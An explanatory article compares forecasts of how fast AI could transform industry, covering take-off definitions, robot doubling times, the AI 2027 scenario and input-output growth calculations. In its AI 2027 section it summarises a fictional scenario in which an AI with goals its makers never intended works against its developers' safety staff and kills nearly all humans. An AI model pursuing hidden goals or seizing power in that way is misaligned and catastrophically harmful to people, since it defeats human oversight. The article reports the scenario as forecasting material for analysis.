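# How long AI would take to transform industry: why some forecasts say two to four years and others ten to twenty

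## What the forecasts measure

An AI take-off is the period between a stated AI milestone and a stated, much larger effect. For industry, the effect is that machines have expanded productive capacity far beyond what people could have built. Some forecasters expect this two to four years after AI can do most human intellectual work. Others expect it to take ten to twenty years, and economists generally doubt that it will happen.

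Forecasters share a set of terms but use them loosely. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do the intellectual work people do, at a competitive cost. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, with little or no human help. Forecasters differ on whether it comes before or after AGI. An *industrial explosion* is rapid, compounding growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour.

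The industrial explosion depends on a standard idea in economics called constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the workers, tools and factories roughly doubles output. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, points out that a modern economy can reinvest its output in tools and factories but cannot manufacture workers, so there are soon too few people to use the extra equipment. General-purpose robots would remove that limit, because income from their work would pay for more robots, and the workforce would grow along with the factories.

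### Where the clock starts and stops

A forecast of "three years" means little until the reader knows which events it runs between. Forecasters start counting at automated AI research, at AGI, at superintelligence, or at a robot prototype good enough for general work. They stop at the first doubling of output, at the point where robot-run industry matches human industry, at hundreds of millions of robots in service, or at a thousandfold expansion. A forecast that runs from superintelligence to the first doubling leaves out most of the growth, as well as the time it took to reach superintelligence.

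The blog post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) shows how much the length of a forecast depends on its start and end points. It predicts automated AI research in 2028–2032, generally useful robots in 2030–2034, robot-run industry matching human industry in 2034–2039, and a thousand times that capacity in 2044–2050. The thousandfold expansion comes sixteen to eighteen years after automated research, while parity with human industry comes six or seven years after automated research and four or five years after useful robots. All three figures describe the same scenario, but a reader who saw them in separate articles would think they were conflicting forecasts.

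The short and long forecasts form two clusters, partly because they use different endpoints and partly because the forecasters disagree. Todd describes two camps. One expects AI to improve its own algorithms, causing a burst of AI progress that lasts three to twelve months and is followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The other expects everything to speed up gradually over five to twenty years, because the process depends on building chips and robots. People in the faster camp tend to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, while those in the slower camp tend to be economists.

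### Intelligence and its effects

Take-off did not originally refer to industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined its speed by the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter guide for a reading group on the book, Bostrom called a take-off slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. The model behind these categories was a ratio:

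rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past a point Bostrom called crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the effort, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely. The guide's author disagreed, and thought the most doubtful step was the claim that crossover, or explosive growth, would come soon after AI reaches human level.

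Bostrom's interval starts and ends at levels of intelligence, so a machine could go from one to the other inside a data centre before anyone built a new factory. Tom Davidson, now at the research institute Forethought, therefore distinguished two kinds of take-off in the *Takeoff speeds report*. *Capability take-off* runs from significantly capable AI to billions of AGIs. *Impact take-off* runs from AI that matters to the economy, adding perhaps $5 trillion a year to world output, to AI that transforms it on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance by multiplying the growth rate by ten.

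Davidson's best-known estimate measures AI capability. It is the time between AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. The median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, as the blogger snewman reports in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and that an organisation that made it a priority could complete the engineering within a year. The estimate doesn't cover whether organisations would make it a priority, or physical work such as steelmaking, so it is not a forecast of how long AI would take to transform industry.

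AI's economic impact can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. Regulation and caution could keep capable AI out of the economy for decades, so that a fast capability take-off produced a slow impact. Or the delays could shrink as the systems improved, and the impact would then arrive faster than the capability had. Limited physical equipment can also slow the impact. In Davidson's growth model, if machinery and technology stay fixed while the supply of cognitive labour goes to infinity, output rises only about fourfold. That figure follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it, but a similar limit applies in construction, where adding architects eventually stops helping without more bricks.

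When AGI will arrive is a separate question. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence on it. AI companies' revenue had grown very rapidly, and the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every four months, but models still struggled with messy work such as running a shop. This evidence helps in forecasting when AGI will arrive, but is of little help in forecasting how long AI would then take to transform industry.

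The start date and the running time are related, though, and writers describe the relationship differently. Davidson notes that if the difficulty of training AGI is held fixed, a faster take-off implies a *later* AGI, because the weaker systems that came before it must have done less to speed up research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, expects people who believe in slow take-off to have later dates for AGI as well. These claims are compatible because Davidson compares worlds in which AGI is equally hard to build, while Cotra compares people, who usually also disagree about how hard it is to build.

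### Cotra's yardstick

Cotra's remark comes from *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence about current disagreements over AI risk. Ten years earlier, people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century away. By 2026, even people fairly relaxed about the danger often put it ten or even five years away. Cotra suspects that many of them combine very short timelines to AGI with very long timelines to AI changing the physical world, having moved their scepticism from when AGI will arrive to what happens afterwards.

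Cotra proposes measuring take-off by progress in physical technology, to expose that hidden disagreement. One year of progress is the average amount of discovery and improvement per year over roughly the past twenty years, in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra then asks how many years of progress each calendar year would bring if, in 2028, AI became able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields.

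Cotra plots two answers and describes a third:

- **Fast take-off.** AI improves its own software until, within months, it is unfathomably superhuman. Physical technology barely moves in the meantime. Then technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or days.
- **Slow take-off.** AI still improves AI, but the loop needs physical automation of everything AI depends on, so it turns more gradually. Signs of it appear in the physical world before AI can fully replace scientists, and the world becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years.
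- **No take-off.** Research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps up a pace that would otherwise have flagged.

The meaning of "slow" has changed since 2014. Cotra calls a transformation that takes a few years slow, while Bostrom would have called it moderate. Todd cites Forethought's estimate that a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. That is a speedup of more than ten times on Cotra's scale, well within the "slow" scenario.

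Cotra drew the curves to illustrate what people believe, so they are not evidence for any of the three views, but they do show why the parameter matters. The first country to build AGI could impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, but not if AI only sped up research slightly. Cotra also warns that people who expect AGI within a year or two often set a lower bar for it than others do. Measuring from that earlier point makes the take-off look longer.

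This yardstick is limited for industry because it counts discoveries and better processes, and a better process can exist for years before anyone has built many plants that use it. Technology could advance a long way while the stock of factories stayed about the same size. Conceivably, robots could also multiply fairly ordinary machinery a thousandfold with little new technology. Forecasts of industrial expansion therefore have to count the machinery itself.

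### What doubling does to the numbers

Most of these forecasts use a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. For a continuous growth rate *g*, it is ln 2 ÷ *g*, or roughly 0.69 ÷ *g*. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. If robot-run industry doubles every year, it takes one year to double and ten years to grow about a thousandfold, so "one year" and "ten years" both correctly describe the same growth.

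Even very fast growth can take decades to expand an economy a thousandfold. Todd cites a model from the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 push economic growth to 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the economy would double every 2.6 years and grow a thousandfold in 26. At the world economy's present doubling time, which Davidson puts at about 24 years, the same expansion would take about 240 years.

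Doubling times need not stay constant, either. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the take-off is slow by this definition, yet ten doublings take just under eight years. Shrinking doubling times have some historical precedent. In the figures Davidson compiled, each of the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 took between a half and about a third as long as the one before it, though no doubling since then has cut the time by as much as half. Doubling times also can't shrink forever, because, as Todd notes, an industry can't double faster than it can build a complete new set of the solar panels, chip factories and robots it consists of. One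 of the main differences between the forecasts is how long that takes.

### How far AI research is already automated

Forecasts that start from automated AI research can now draw on data from inside AI companies. Anthropic rates its own research work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. In August 2026, its model Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

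OpenAI's account is similar. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But among the tasks they completed successfully that would take a human four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. People also still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

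METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. The two figures cover different periods, and the second is self-reported, but the gap between them fits OpenAI's observation that the steps AI does least well come to limit overall progress. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

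METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI R&D. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He summarized METR's view as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training unaided, but that development could by default speed up further. If Mowshowitz's extrapolation holds, automated research will arrive before the 2028–2032 window in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*. Every later date in that timeline could then come earlier, but the three to five years it allows for turning human industry over to robots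 would be no shorter.

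## AI 2027 and "The Industrial Explosion": robots that double in about a year

Most of the numbers behind the fast view come from two forecasts published in spring 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April, tells a story with specific dates about a fictional American company that builds superintelligence. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published in May, estimates how quickly robots could multiply once AI could control them well. Both estimate that the first doubling would take about a year. Neither claims much precision. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and *AI 2027* compares its task to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars.

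The agreement between *AI 2027* and "The Industrial Explosion" is weaker evidence than it looks, because both are connected to Forethought's work. For a short treatment, *AI 2027* cites *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a Forethought report from that March with which it "basically agree[s]". Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote "The Industrial Explosion", also work with Forethought and thank Moorhouse for feedback.

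### The industrial phase of AI 2027

During 2027, the scenario's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The story branches late that year, and the dates below come from the "race" ending, in which the company keeps using its AI even though its safety staff suspect it of working against them.

| Date in the scenario | Industrial step | Time since superintelligence |
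|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI surpasses people at all tasks | 0 |
| During 2028 | The US and China open special economic zones for new factories and laboratories | under 1 year |
| End of 2028 | The zones turn out a million robots a month | 1 year |
| Late 2029 | Robots and factories overcrowd the zones, and more zones open around the world | about 2 years |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy fills the old and new zones and large parts of the ocean | a little over 2 years |

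In the zones, governments waive red tape and the AI acts as central planner. Each superpower builds them because its AI warns that the other side is preparing new weapons. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI work there for very high pay, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new industrial capacity is used to build more capacity, and the rest makes weapons and consumer goods. In mid-2030 the AI, which never had the goals its makers intended, decides the remaining people are in the way and kills nearly all of them.

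*AI 2027* puts the zones' doubling time at about a year without outside trade, and at less in practice because they can trade with everyone else. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in the notes that trade helps most at the start, when a small robot economy can buy or scrap what a large human economy has already made, and helps less once the robots need more than people can supply. Overall, economic growth in the scenario speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which would cut a twenty-year doubling time to seven or eight months.

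Neither rate seems fast enough to produce the scenario's ending. At a steady one-year doubling, production grows from a million robots a month at the end of 2028 to a little over two million a month by early 2030, with about twenty million built in between. With doublings of seven or eight months, the total is nearer thirty million. Carmakers already build more vehicles than that every year, so the ocean coverage in the table's last row would require either machines far larger than the word "robot" suggests or a doubling time well below the stated one.

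### Car plants, grass and algae

The first reason for the forecast is that existing factories can change what they make. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a company with superintelligence would probably buy car factories, or form partnerships with their owners, because robots need much the same components and materials as cars. The factories would make humanoid robots, construction and mining robots, autonomous vehicles and machine tools. The team guessed that superintelligences could convert the economy about five times faster than the United States did in the Second World War.

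The guess of five is based on the fact that the best industrial managers build much faster than average ones, which suggests that human skill hasn't reached a ceiling. Kokotajlo reasons that if Elon Musk can build twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. But the argument doesn't show how far above Musk the ceiling is. It also treats every delay as one that better management could shorten. A superintelligent manager might settle a supplier dispute in minutes, but concrete would still cure at the usual rate, and a thousand-hour machine test would still take a thousand hours.

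Asked how much regulation, lobbying and slow adoption would delay the conversion, Kokotajlo answered "Enormously", and said that was why it would take a whole year. He thinks the historical rate already includes such obstacles, because wartime factories faced them too, and that the fivefold speedup should apply to them as well. His argument holds only if governments treat the build-up like a war. He expects them to, because a country that declined to build robots while its rival built them would eventually lose to that rival.

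The second ground is a calculation that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces its own weight in vehicles in under five months. The plant makes about 750,000 vehicles a year at around two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. Its own weight is estimated from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons. The plant probably weighs less than that, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports.

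This shows that a modern assembly plant can handle a lot of material relative to its size, but not that it could reproduce itself in five months. Its steel, battery cells, chips and glass come from other factories, whose buildings and machines would also have to double, as would the smelters, mines and power stations that supply them. Weight is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a ton of car body is much easier to make than a ton of the precision tooling that shapes it.

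The third ground is that plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. In the interview, Kokotajlo argues that if grass can double every few weeks with only sun and a little water, then physics permits a collection of machines that does the same. *AI 2027* goes further and describes hypothetical artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the ocean in two months, while engineered predators turn them into useful products. It suggests that designers could improve on nature, because an organism has to carry everything it needs inside one body, while an economy can divide the work among specialised machines.

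Organisms show that matter can copy itself that fast, but they are much weaker evidence of what engineers could build, or when. Grass makes only more grass, whereas a robot economy must also make chips, motors and furnaces, some of them at temperatures and purities that no organism can manage. Organisms also reach their top speed only while food and space last. Algae can double within hours but have never covered the ocean, because nutrients run out and other creatures eat them. The biological examples therefore give an upper bound on how fast a very advanced technology could double. The car plant is a more relevant comparison for the first doubling, which would use machines much like today's, even though it leaves out the plant's suppliers.

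### Why factories lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the burst of AI progress and to be slower. They think AI will probably automate mental work first, because the tasks in a field such as AI research are less varied than physical ones and are done entirely on computers. This work also produces documents, code and meeting notes that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect.

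The slower speed has two causes. First, robot technology is improving more slowly. The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess a doubling time of one to four years for robots, based partly on Goldman Sachs figures in which costs recently fell by 40% a year, compared with an earlier forecast of 15–20%. Second, robots take longer to copy. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but it will need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

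Their forecast has three stages:

1. AI directs human workers.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories make more robot factories.
3. Very small machines build things close to the fastest speed that physics allows, which the authors call nanotechnology.

The first stage needs no new robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. AI would also study the data to improve whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as the product of three gains:

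| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2 | People whose mental work AI has replaced move into physical jobs |

The product is twelve, which "The Industrial Explosion" rounds to ten. Each multiplier has some basis, but multiplying them assumes that the gains are independent and that machinery and materials keep up. Twice as many welders, each working twice as fast, need about four times the steel and probably more welding equipment. Some of a top firm's lead also comes from better equipment, which advice can't quickly supply, and the paper lowers its estimate for firms to allow for this. Davidson's earlier growth model, which held machinery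 fixed, allowed only about a fourfold gain. That model didn't move office workers onto building sites, so both figures can be right, but the lower one shows how much the gain depends on equipment. A tenfold gain would also happen only once. After that, people would be working about as efficiently as they can, and further growth would need robots.

In the second stage, a large set of factories would reproduce as a whole, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because today's equipment suits human bodies. More efficient shapes would follow as factories stop requiring a human form. Nanotechnology comes last because small things are faster to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than large animals, and a small object has more surface relative to its volume, so it can take in material more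 quickly.

### Estimating the first robot doubling

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if physical technology stayed as it is today but AI could control robots as skilfully as people control their bodies.

The first estimate starts from what factories produce. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The report prints billions for both figures, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) If all of that value were new factories and machines, manufacturing would produce as much capital as it already had in 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years. The report treats this as the doubling time, which is right if the new equipment produces nothing until the full set is ready. If each new machine started contributing at once, capital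 would grow at a continuous rate of 48% a year and double in about 1.4 years.

The authors then adjust the figure and arrive at about one year or less. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, although ambitious builders have done it faster, and the authors again cite Tesla's Shanghai plant. The calculation also leaves out the labour cost of making the equipment, very roughly half the total, but they expect robots to be cheaper than people and automated factories to run day and night. They also think superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

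Much of that result comes from the last adjustment, which nobody has measured. The value that manufacturers add also doesn't account for the capital in mines, power stations and railways, which would have to grow too. A fuller calculation would follow purchases between industries, as input-output tables do.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn the price of another one. A labourer in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as much work, and if it also matched highly productive workers, it would do six times as much, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for a copy in five months.

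Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. Today's price includes only a small charge for the factory, because its owner spreads the building cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, each new generation would need new factories and would have to pay for them within that year, which would raise this part of the price tenfold. If it doubled every two years, the increase would be fivefold. A robot also has 4.8 times as long to earn in two years as in five months, though "The Industrial Explosion" gives the figure as six. Since the factory is only part of the price, two years looks about long enough.

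Construction speed also suggests a longer doubling time. A new factory now takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would mean finishing one in weeks. The paper estimates that both problems stop mattering at a doubling time of around two years, so it lengthens its estimate to between one and two years. It then adjusts for AI taking over the planning and engineering that people do today. If that work makes up half the cost of a robot, the doubling time halves, to about a year or less. The paper treats this method as less reliable than the first.

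They give several reasons why real growth might start faster. People would help build the early robots, and existing factories could switch to making them, so robots wouldn't have to build everything from scratch until the technology had improved. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was high. But those products grew inside a much larger economy that supplied their materials and machines, and robot-run industry would lose that help once it outgrew the rest of the economy.

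The report is not quite consistent about how long the first doubling would take. The estimate is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "on the order of a few years" at the end of the supporting appendix. At a constant rate, ten doublings would take a decade if each took one year, and three decades if each took three.

### How much faster later doublings could be

Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to grow faster over time, because industries usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it (economists call this an experience curve). They argue that if robots became twice as easy to make, the robot population would grow twice as fast. Good data on robots doesn't exist, so they look at how many times production in other industries has to double before the cost halves. It takes about three doublings for the economy as a whole, and between one and ten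 for most of the industries they list. Computer chips, a famous exception, needed only a fifth of a doubling. For robots, they settle on one to five doublings.

That range has a large effect on the time to a thousandfold expansion, which takes ten doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and the pace stays constant, ten doublings take ten years. If the doubling time halves after every five doublings, they take seven and a half years. If it halves after every three, they take about five and a half, and if it halves after each one, they take about two.

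The weak step in this argument is inferring faster production from falling costs. Experience curves measure cost, and a product can become cheaper without becoming quicker to make. If robots fell to half their price while a chip factory still took two years to build, the robot economy would be richer but might not grow any faster. Davidson and Hadshar recognise that their calculation leaves out factories and infrastructure, and that any essential equipment that improved slowly could hold back the rest.

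They estimate the maximum speed from how fast living things reproduce. Bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to build an industrial economy, so the authors look at creatures with brains. Fruit flies grow from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to a hundred eggs a day, so a population can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats need about six weeks. The authors take "days or weeks" as the limit.

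"The Industrial Explosion" also checks whether robot numbers could grow enough on Earth to reach such speeds. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to the planet, and a human body runs on about 100. If robots were as efficient as people and used 5% of the sunlight, the Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them. Companies have so far built fewer than 10⁵ humanoid robots, which leaves room for nine orders of magnitude of growth, or about thirty doublings. With experience curves at the slow end of the range, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days by the time robots reached the limit. The middle of the range gives a few hours, and the fast end gives less than a second. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the curves must flatten at some point, but the calculation can't show where.

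Raw materials might also limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar guess that energy rather than materials would set the final limit, since people have repeatedly found substitutes or new deposits when a resource seemed about to run out. *AI 2027* predicts that millions of superintelligences will find new mines and invent machines for mining the seabed. The historical record is encouraging, but it comes from economies that took decades to double and so had much longer to adjust.

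### New dates for the start

The *AI 2027* team has changed its mind several times about when this process would begin. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 while the team was writing and had moved to 2029 by the 80,000 Hours interview. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario places the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence in 2027. At the slower pace, it would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

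Then the dates moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that actual progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

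The newest revision, of 10 November 2026, is the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if those humans had to work without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which they take to imply that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4%. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

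Others doubt the change or its size. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Cotra shares much of the alarm, but she agrees that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

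These dates are all for AI that does intellectual work, so they affect when the industrial transformation starts but not necessarily how long it takes. If superintelligence came a year later than in *AI 2027*, production of a million robots a month would move from the end of 2028 to the end of 2029, still one year after superintelligence.

If superintelligence arrives earlier, the industrial phase could take longer, because fewer robots and factories would already exist. The notes to *AI 2027* assume that companies such as Tesla will have built large fleets of robots by 2027, along with the factories to make them, and will have the data that the fleets collect. Physical automation can also affect forecasts of AI progress. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead shortened some of the slowest simulated AI take-offs because the model ignored automated chip research and production. He thought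 this automation would make a take-off of more than five years quite unlikely.

### The objection from the factory floor

People who have worked in factories often reject the step from automated AI research to working robots, complaining that researchers treat manufacturing as a software problem with a few details missing. Even bending sheet metal is very hard to teach to a machine, and many ordinary tasks in a plant need a specialist, not just an intelligent person. A machinist's finger can feel a step of a thousandth of an inch that a video would miss. Even with capable robots, a builder needs permits, raw materials and transport. One critic with long experience of industrial sites thinks the first self-building factories would take years even in an extremely aggressive case, and expects an industrial robotics company founded today to mature around 2040.

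Defenders of the scenario reply that if AI companies are close to automating all of AI research, they should also be close to robots that can build and run power plants, mines and chip factories, because the automated researchers would work on robotics too. They accept that power, chips and equipment limit growth, but think the limits aren't tight enough to rule out the rates they forecast. Kokotajlo adds that a true superintelligence would need no more practice than a person to learn physical tasks, and perhaps less. He imagines one controlling the arms of a robot like Tesla's Optimus, and says building enough robots would be more of a bottleneck than learning to use them. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, one reader argues that inaccurate physics in today's simulators holds back robot training, and that AI well short of AGI could do much to fix it.

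Kokotajlo cites SpaceX, which moved several times faster than its rivals, as evidence that better management can greatly speed up heavy industry. The factory critic also uses SpaceX, noting that it was founded before Facebook and took far longer to mature, which suggests that even an unusually fast industrial company is slow next to a software company. Both observations are correct, and they fit a forecast in which AI makes industry several times faster but software still advances much faster than industry.

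The reply is strongest once superintelligence exists, since by definition it would be better than the factory's own specialists at nearly every intellectual task. It is weaker for the period just before, when AI might design excellent AI systems but still need long trials to learn how metal bends. Human workers directed by AI could help during that period because they can already do manual work, and both forecasts use them for the first phase of growth. But the number of workers can't double in a year, so the one-year doubling can't begin until robots do most of their work.

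## A calculation from input-output tables: four years to the first doubling, then about one

Davidson and Hadshar's one-year estimate covers only the capital that manufacturers own. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has since done the calculation for the whole supply chain in a 2026 series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* and a shorter essay.

Binder calculates that an automated economy could double about every year once its industries were in the best proportions for growth. Binder also estimates how long today's economy would take to get there. Energy output would first double about four years after machines could do all the work that production needs. The next doubling would take about two years, and after that the pace would approach one doubling a year. Binder assumes that AI automates today's production methods without improving them, and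 the calculation doesn't involve superintelligence.

### What the tables record

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, it shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Military planners then used the tables to study how quickly industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

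The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables. The latest detailed set covers about 400 industries in 2017.

Purchases alone don't show how fast an economy can grow, because a steel mill uses up its ore and coal but keeps its furnaces for decades. Binder therefore adds official data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how quickly they wear out. The calculation also counts the public roads, water systems and power companies that industries use as part of their capital, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

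These entries are in dollars, but Binder uses them to track physical output. GDP would measure an industrial explosion poorly, because prices would collapse once machines made nearly everything, including more machines.

### A two-sector example

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. A small invented economy shows how the method works.

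Suppose an economy has only steel mills and machine shops, and both use the same kind of machine. A machine in a mill makes 30 tons of steel a year. A machine in a shop builds one new machine a year, using 10 tons of steel. One machine in twenty wears out each year. Robots do all the work, and nobody consumes anything.

With 400 machines, the best split is 100 in the mills and 300 in the shops. The mills make 3,000 tons of steel, which is what the shops need to build 300 machines. Twenty of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock of 400 grows by 280. At that growth rate, 0.7 a year, the economy doubles in about one year.

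Any other split gives slower growth. With 200 machines in each place, the shops could build only 200 machines a year, most of the steel would go unused, and the growth rate would be 0.45. With more than 300 machines in the shops, some would stand idle for lack of steel.

The same accounting works for 400 industries:

x = Ax + Dx + gCx

Here x lists every industry's output, Ax is the materials that production uses up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and Cx is the equipment in place. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which some mix of outputs balances this equation for every good at once. For machines in the example, the equation is 300 = 0 + 20 + 400g, so g is 0.7.

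Von Neumann's original version divides time into periods and solves for the largest factor by which every industry can expand from one period to the next. According to QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a maximum exists if every activity uses some input and production makes every good it uses. Human labour breaks the second condition, so the calculation needs full automation.

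### About a year to double

How fast the US economy could grow on this basis depends on how many hours a week its equipment runs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these annual growth rates:

| Use of existing equipment | Free labour | Expected robot and computing costs | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full output during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
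| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At the expected costs, the first three rows correspond to doubling times of ten to fifteen months. The last row is a theoretical maximum, because cutting tools wear out and hot equipment has to cool. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, since robots could do maintenance faster than human crews.

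Replacing workers costs little in this model. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot body costs $30,000, which it would earn back in about six weeks if it worked nearly all the time at $30 an hour. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where one $425,000 server could replace about 130 workers. If each worker costs $70,000 a year, the server would pay for itself in under three weeks (the series puts it at about a week). Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% of the fastest-growing economy, and data centres 0.5%.

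The computing estimate is the less certain of the two because it relies on a rough figure for how much computation matches a human brain, and plausible values span a factor of ten thousand. In the table above, a tenfold rise in robot and computing costs cuts the growth rate by about 40%, and the doubling time for round-the-clock operation rises from under eleven months to eighteen, although Binder writes in the essay that even a rise that large would not affect growth significantly. So the conclusion that replacing labour is cheap holds for the expected costs but not across the whole range.

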